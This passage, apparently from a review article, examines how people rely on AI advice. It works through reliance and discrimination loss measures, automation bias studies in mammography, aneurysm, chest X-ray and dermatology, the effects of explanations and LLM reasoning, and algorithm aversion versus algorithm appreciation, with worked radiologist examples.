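The last figure needs some working. The radiologist sided with the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, 14 times rightly and four times wrongly. An ideal decision-maker who could side with it only 18 times would spend all 18 on scans where the AI was right. She would still miss two of those 20 scans, but would keep her own answer on the other ten. That gives 60 + 18 + 10, or 88. The two losses are then

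reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = (88 − 80) / 10 = 0.8.

Most of her loss came from misjudging which advice to take, and little from taking it too rarely. By Guo and colleagues' definition she under-relies, because she follows the AI in 60% of disagreements when the ideal rate is 67%. Making her more sceptical, as the traditional count of 70% over-reliance would suggest, could also make her reject more of the right advice. It would be better to show her where the model tends to fail. Telling her its overall accuracy is more useful when the reliance loss is large.

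Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. The method can also show that an experiment had almost no chance of finding a benefit. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the people's answers.

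The benchmark of 90 assumes that something in the scans or the advice shows which of the two is right. Otherwise, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, the benchmark would fall to 80, and there would be no avoidable loss to divide up. In a real experiment nobody knows how much the available information reveals, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. Their framework works with any scoring rule, so a hospital could count a missed pneumonia as several times worse than a false alarm. It doesn't yet cover answers on a continuous scale, where a person might choose a figure between her own and the AI's.

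### What the experiments can't capture

All the measures based on disagreement leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. This excludes 70 of the radiologist's 100 scans, including the ten where both are wrong. Those ten are the most troublesome for correcting a model, because the radiologist would confirm the wrong label and the software would train on it.

A self-reliance score can be based on few cases, because it counts only those where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 16 reviews, eight of them with wrong advice. Participants' first answers were right a little over half the time, so one person's score would typically be based on about four reviews. Such scores can be used to compare large groups, but they are a poor measure of any one person's self-reliance.

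Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as the judge-advisor design does, changes the reliance the experiment is meant to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which lay participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw it immediately, but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow it in. Results from this design may not apply to a radiologist whose software displays its score next to the scan, because she never makes a separate first judgement.

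The first answer also stops being independent once somebody has used the system for a while. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025), 46 lay participants diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever from lists of symptoms. When people worked with a model that predicted dengue too often, their own first answers shifted towards dengue over 60 cases. This could make over-reliance look smaller than it is, because once a person has learned the model's mistake, their first answer agrees with the wrong advice and the case drops out of both scores.

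Researchers also raise the share of wrong advice, because a good model makes too few errors for a short experiment. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose hotel reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. Von Felten and colleagues did the same with two models that were 82% and 73% accurate. This gives enough wrong advice to calculate both scores, but someone who sees an error in half the cases may become far more suspicious than someone who sees one in seven. It also makes tests of calibration ambiguous. A participant who estimates the hotel-review model's accuracy at 65% is 15 points too high for the advice she saw and 21 points too low for the model overall.

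Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real model. Specialists will often start with more correct answers that wrong advice could make them abandon, and they will often have better grounds for rejecting advice, so crowd workers' scores predict theirs poorly. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on people who can contest or change the AI's advice, or on how reliance develops as a system changes. To study a radiologist who corrects her classifier, researchers would need to record her first answer, the advice and her final answer for each version of the model. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a change in her scores came from her judgement or from the new model making different mistakes.

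## When do people accept wrong AI advice?

The relative scores in the previous section show how often a radiologist gives up a correct diagnosis because the classifier disagrees, but not why. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among users of medical software.

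### Effort, vigilance and fluency

One proposed reason is that checking takes effort. Suppose a radiologist uses a classifier that is wrong on 5% of scans, and a careful second reading takes her ten minutes and reveals half of its errors. To catch one error, she would have to reread 40 scans on average, which would take nearly seven hours. If the classifier were wrong on 30% of scans, she would catch one about every 67 minutes. It can therefore be sensible to accept an accurate model's advice unchecked, although this means accepting nearly all of its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

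People may also check an AI's advice less carefully after it has been right many times in a row. After the AI has flagged 50 scans correctly, a radiologist may only glance at the 51st, even if a proper look would take just a few seconds longer.

Fluent explanations could mislead an expert even when she is paying full attention. If the software adds that a cloudy patch "has an irregular border", the sentence reads like a medical finding and may change how she sees a border that had looked ambiguous.

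An experiment can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If people accept wrong advice to save effort, they should accept more of it when checking takes longer, even if the model's track record and wording stay the same. If they have lost vigilance, they should accept a given wrong answer more often after a run of right ones than after an obvious mistake. If fluent wording persuades them, rewording the same answer on the same case should change how often they accept it. Eye tracking can also help, because people who are saving effort or have lost vigilance will look less at the evidence, whereas a persuaded reader may study it just as long. Few experiments isolate a single cause, so there is more evidence about how much wrong advice people accept than about why they accept it.

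### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

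In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The last two columns show how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable:

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
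|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammogram study, nobody graded mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. For example, if those readers would have graded 60% correctly alone, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. The aneurysm study measures the harm directly, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. Among the least experienced readers, 19 of the 30 readings were "unremarkable" without AI and 7 were with it.

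Experience reduced the harm in both studies, but did not eliminate it in the mammogram study, even though the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine. One possible reason for the difference is that a reader can follow a blood vessel from image to image and see that a supposed aneurysm is something else, whereas a BI-RADS grade is a judgement on a scale. A radiologist who changes her grade by one because of the AI's suggestion may not feel that she has been overruled.

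The ten correct suggestions at the start might have made the radiologists less vigilant, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because everyone received them. To test this, researchers would need another group whose first ten suggestions included some mistakes.

Eye tracking provides better evidence about checking. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71%, but it fell to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less, not that a convincing argument changed their minds. This fits both the effort and the vigilance accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

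### A biased model whose heatmaps showed the fault

The radiologist in our example can see the metal token highlighted on her heatmap. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing such a fault keeps clinicians from being misled by it. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

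Each clinician was to judge two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points:

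| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The model's fault was therefore visible to the clinicians, who also had plenty of evidence in the symptoms and laboratory results to check its answer against. Fluent wording can't explain why they were misled, because a heatmap has no words. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heatmap communicates.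 A clinician who sees bones highlighted on a chest X-ray may conclude only that the model examined the chest. The participants were not specialist radiologists, who might have seen more quickly that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia.

### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those assigned to the flawed suggestions scored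 significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

According to the newsletter AI-Rx, a weaker source, the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. The group whose suggestions included errors scored 14 points lower, and its first-choice diagnoses were right 18.3 points less often. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, as the mammogram study did, and doesn't support the newsletter's claim that "AI exposure" caused the drop. The trial does show that people who know about AI's errors and are free to ignore its advice can still make mistakes by following it. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because there was no group of untrained physicians.

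*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below accuracy without AI advice.

### The 2026 dermatology study

Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and other institutions compared written explanations with other kinds, and lay people with physicians. Their article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The details here come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

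In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten of each person's photographs and wrong on two. Depending on their group, participants saw only its prediction and confidence, or also a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Accuracy averaged 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change from people's unaided answers, in percentage points:

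| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia's account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. The preprint describes the rise from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%, which is the difference between the two figures, and the third column is the average of the first two, weighted ten to two. The written explanation accounts for only part of the 13 and 21 points. A prediction alone raised accuracy by 9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by about 5 more points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6 or 7 when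 it was wrong.

In every row, accuracy fell about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much when the AI was wrong as it rose when the AI was right. If these changes stayed the same with a less accurate AI, its advice would help overall only if it was right more than about 61% to 63% of the time, whichever type of explanation it gave. Written explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them noticeably better at judging when to follow it. When the AI was right, people also trusted written explanations more than heatmaps or similar images, and the difference was clearer among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

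In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in photographs, with and without an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first choice was right on 11.5% of the photographs without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, so Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

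That is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is poor evidence for it. They started at 11.5%, so their accuracy couldn't fall by 21 points. The lay participants started at about 70% on an easier task with only two possible answers, so theirs could fall much further. A better measure would be how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving 320 medical students the physicians' task. They called participants deferential if all their right answers were on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But the label depends on skill as well as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of images would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong. The same problem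 affects the finding that lay participants labelled deferential were less accurate without AI (65.8%) than the others (72.5%).

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, which could cause anchoring, a pull towards the first answer they see. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Each of the eight physician groups had about 19 people, so this is a difference of three or four physicians. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for physicians or lay people. The study gives some reason to worry about anchoring in physicians, but Columbia DBMI overstates the effect by claiming that the order mattered almost as much as expertise.

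### Written reasoning from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had little opportunity to check the AI's answers. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Four were right and four wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

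There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and the rates for right ones:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 |
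| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The last column measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since someone who accepted answers at random would average zero. People who saw the full reasoning scored exactly the same as those who saw arguments for both sides. Compared with people who saw no reasoning, they accepted slightly more wrong answers but far more right ones. These figures don't support the sharp contrast that Palod and colleagues draw. They conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

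The paper also states that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw only the answer and lowest (40.9%) among those who saw both sides. Two-sided arguments did reduce the acceptance of wrong answers, which matters when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it often is in medicine. However, each group made only about 200 judgements, so its overall accuracy is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and none of the differences in how well the groups told right answers from wrong ones is reliable.

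The effect of wording is easier to isolate. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 crowd workers one moral scenario each, with a model's verdict and its written reasoning. In some versions of the reasoning, the researchers left out a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also randomly varied the tone from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

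Readers reported an error in 69% of the versions with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the versions that had none, so a missing step raised the rate by 24 percentage points. Missing steps were the most common error in the ordinary output of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. They are probably hard to notice because readers can fill in the step themselves without realising that the model left it out.

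A confident tone reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one, but barely changed their trust ratings or agreement with the verdict. This is the clearest evidence here that wording alone can make people examine reasoning less critically. However, the experiment used moral scenarios, which have no agreed right answer, so it doesn't show that a confident tone leads people to accept more wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse among clinicians.

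### Do explanations help clinicians tell right from wrong?

To answer this, researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately, as the relative scores do.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations affect reliance on AI advice among 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays with an AI-suggested finding that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions.

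Three experienced radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Correct explanations helped doctors when the suggestion was right but misled them when it was wrong. Suppose the software accurately describes a cloudy patch in the right lung but wrongly attributes it to bleeding. A doctor who checks the description will find that it is true, and may then believe the diagnosis. Explanations full of mistakes helped doctors reject wrong suggestions but also put them off right ones. Making explanations more accurate will therefore not always reduce over-reliance.

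People also differ greatly in how they respond. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images by eye, which is not how they normally do it. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar parts of images from the model's training data. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a useful one.

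The explanations barely changed participants' average agreement with the model, which was 70% without them and 73% with them, but one person's agreement rose from 49% to 98% and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, though participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved. Participants would have done better still by always deferring to the model, whose average error was only 9.4 days.

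The strongest evidence that explanations can improve specialists' accuracy comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations, a statistically significant gain that was unrelated to their experience. Because the gain is an average over right and wrong predictions, it could have come from dermatologists getting better at telling the two apart or from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right.

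Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence that explanations help physicians tell their right diagnoses from their wrong ones. Without AI, the physicians' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the explanations helped in this way even when the AI was wrong. They did not make the physicians more accurate than a bare prediction did, but knowing which diagnoses are doubtful helps a physician decide when to ask a dermatologist.

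## When do people reject correct AI advice?

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist kept her own wrong answer in 6 of the 20 cases where only the classifier was right. She might have done so because she distrusts machines, undervalues advice from anybody, or knew something about the patients that the classifier didn't. Psychologists have mostly studied distrust of machines. They call a preference for human judgement over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion", where "algorithm" means any formula that makes forecasts from data. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors.

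### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people turn against an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In the first of their five experiments, 361 lay participants played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and work experience, and forecast how each student had later ranked in the class, as a percentile. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The experiment had two stages:

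1. Participants saw how well the model forecast 15 students, how well they did themselves, or both. A fourth group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten new students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27, so anyone who watched the model saw it make many large errors. In two later experiments, online workers ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model had a much larger advantage in those experiments, where it was off by about four ranks on average and people by eight.

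In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Judging from the published test statistics, seeing both the model's and the human's results lowered the share who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first experiment, but only about 15 in the larger airline experiment. Most people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better than the human, yet even these people were significantly less likely to choose it in three of the four experiments. Rejecting the model cost participants money, since its forecasts in the first experiment would have earned $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38.

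Watching the model brought people's estimates of its accuracy closer to its real performance but made their choices worse. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model thought 28%. Judging from the payments, the true figure was about 18%. One reason for the worse choices is that people who had watched only the model had not seen how their own forecasts performed. They expected to come within five percentiles 33% of the time, but participants actually did so about 14% of the time.

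People who saw both the model's results and their own still rated the model as more accurate than themselves, at 37% to 32%, but were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't seen its results. A belief that they were more accurate than the model therefore can't explain their choices. Across the experiments, people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human.

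Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive human errors more readily than an algorithm's. Some of this may be leniency towards oneself, because seeing the human forecasts significantly lowered confidence in them only in the one experiment where another participant had made them.

### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference with a different measure. They used the judge-advisor design with numerical estimates. The weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

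weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and their final estimate is 110, they have moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so its weight is 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. Moving away from the advice would give a weight below 0, which the researchers recorded as 0, and overshooting it would give a weight above 1, which they recorded as 1.

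In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were accurate, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The researchers repeated the comparison with two more subjective tasks:

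| Task | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the dating result. These researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

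The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. The participants who preferred algorithms had never seen them make a mistake. In the earlier experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Overconfidence in one's own judgement could therefore explain part of the apparent distrust of machines. It can't explain all of it, because seeing the model's errors also made people less likely to choose the model over a stranger's forecast.

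The experiments also asked people to make different kinds of decisions. A person who gives advice a weight of 0.45 makes a final estimate slightly closer to her own first guess than to the advice. She may count as appreciating algorithms in a comparison of labels, but if she had to choose between her guess and the advice, she might well choose her guess.

People do not consistently prefer either human or algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer system's advice after seeing it make an error. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, across varied settings, people split about equally when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

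### Why most advice gets too little weight

People usually give advice from other people a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35. If the adviser is about as accurate as they are and makes independent errors, the best weight is 0.5. To see why, set the average squared error of each first estimate at 1. Giving the advice a weight of w then produces an average squared error of

(1 − w)² + w².

If a person and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unbiased and independent, the expected squared error of the person's revised estimate, relative to that of their first estimate, depends on how much weight they give the advice. It is 1 if they ignore the advice, 0.625 at a weight of 0.25, and 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. Even a small adjustment removes much of the error, but most people could gain more by moving further toward the advice.

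People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still underuse it more, because better advice deserves more weight. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, one group received an estimate from a randomly chosen person, and another received one from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The first group gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24, when the ideal was 0.5. The second gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34, when the ideal was close to 1. Comparing how people respond to advice labelled as human or algorithmic can therefore show which source they favour, but not whether they rely on it enough.

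An average weight also doesn't show how individuals behave. Ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice have the same average as three who adopt it completely and seven who ignore it. The weights in these experiments varied widely between people, so few participants may have been close to the average.

### Experts who discount good predictions

Expertise can make under-reliance worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online workers. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the probability of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals relied little on advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When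 the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

This is weak evidence about accuracy because it rests on three events. One of them happened after the advice had put its probability at 12%, so ignoring that advice was no disadvantage. The evidence that the professionals discounted all advice is stronger, but it shows a general reluctance to take advice, not a particular dislike of algorithms.

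Radiology provides much better evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported that AI predictions did not help radiologists uniformly, and its 2026 revision concludes that the predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The study's 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from real patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

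The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Their estimates did move towards its predictions, but AI assistance improved their diagnoses only when the AI was highly confident, and made them worse when it was uncertain. Open distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

### Too little weight and double counting

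To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. The comparison uses odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The ideal reader multiplies the odds from her own information by a factor for the AI's prediction. This factor is how much more likely the prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what she already knows. The researchers allow a real reader to weight the two sources differently:

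log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds).

The ideal reader gives the AI and her own information a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1). A reader with b smaller than d gives the AI too little weight relative to her own information, which the researchers call automation neglect.

Suppose our radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the classifier's score should multiply those odds by 16. Her odds should then be 4 to 1, or 80%. If b is 0.5 and d is 1, she multiplies her odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and ends up at 50%.

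The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so they often reflect the same evidence. Suppose a cloudy patch has already convinced our radiologist that pneumonia is 80% likely, and the classifier gives a high score because of the same patch. For someone who hadn't seen the scan, that score might multiply the odds by 9. If she applies the full factor, her odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, or 97%. But if the score reflects only the patch, she has counted the same evidence twice and should have stayed at 80%.

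Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, though less than she could. Double counting can make her worse off than if she had never seen the prediction. On average, the radiologists in the study gave the AI too little weight, but they also double counted, changing their minds in cases where its prediction added little new information. It is therefore misleading to summarise the study as radiologists ignoring a good AI.

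This also helps reconcile the study with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. A radiologist can follow some wrong advice and still use an AI too little overall.

### When an expert has good reason to disagree

The AI in the radiology study received only the X-ray. A doctor usually also has the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and the ordering physician's notes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area that probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, the cloudiness is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a stronger possibility. A radiologist who knows there is no cough can reasonably give less weight to a confident prediction of pneumonia.

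Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they weren't necessarily right whenever they disagreed with it. The experiment could test whether the history helped separately from whether the radiologists were right to disagree, because the researchers controlled who saw the history and who saw the AI's predictions. A hospital's record of overrides can't separate the two, since it rarely shows what the doctor knew when she overrode the AI.

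Experts will sometimes reject correct advice even when they have good reason to disagree. Suppose our classifier is right on 80% of all scans, but only 40% of those where the patient's notes contradict it. If the radiologist rejects its answer on ten such scans, she is right on six and wrong on four. The relative scores from the section on measurement would count those four as under-reliance, although rejecting the advice was the best policy for all ten. To tell whether such errors come from a poor policy or from chance, researchers need to know how often the AI is right among cases that look the same to the expert.

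Participants in the admissions and airline experiments had the same data as the model, so private information can't justify their rejecting its advice. The national security professionals could have known things that the advisers didn't, but they were less accurate, so there is no sign that any extra knowledge helped.

### Does trust recover after a visible error?

"Seeing an algorithm err" can mean seeing many errors or only one. In the admissions task, the model came within five percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time, so participants watched a long series of misses. A radiologist, by contrast, might see a good classifier fail once after using it for months. Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's choices right after the errors, so their results don't show how long the aversion lasts.

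A 2026 experiment looked at the reverse situation, in which an AI corrects a person's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 lay participants to play students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. An AI then caught the mistake, either because the adviser consulted it or because it monitored the conversation automatically. In the version without AI, the adviser found the mistake in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Afterwards, they rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

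| Who caught the mistake | No mistake made | Mistake made and corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI that the adviser consulted | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI that monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Mistakes also lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, even though somebody always corrected them. People who had seen the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who had seen it find nothing wrong. The drops in the table suggest that AI monitoring may have protected the adviser's reputation, but they did not differ significantly from each other, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

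If patients respond as the participants did, a patient who sees a classifier detect a pneumonia that our radiologist missed could trust her less without trusting the classifier more. This is a considerable extrapolation, since the experiment was about course planning. The AI in the experiment was also always right and gave no reasons or indication of its confidence, so participants had little basis for judging it.

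Each person took part in only one session, so the experiment can't show whether trust recovers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko, which found that trust can fall sharply after an obvious error and that later corrections may partly repair it. A direct test would measure trust and reliance before an error, just after it, and again after a long run of good advice. It would also need a comparison group that received the same good advice but never saw the error.

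Recovery of trust may depend on whether people think the system can improve. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants rated the human as better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91, and gave similar ratings for getting better with practice. These ratings were reasonable, because the model never changed during the experiments. A radiologist who reports the metal token and then receives an updated classifier has less reason to assume that it will repeat the error, provided that somebody has tested the update.

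## Do explanations help people judge a model they are teaching?

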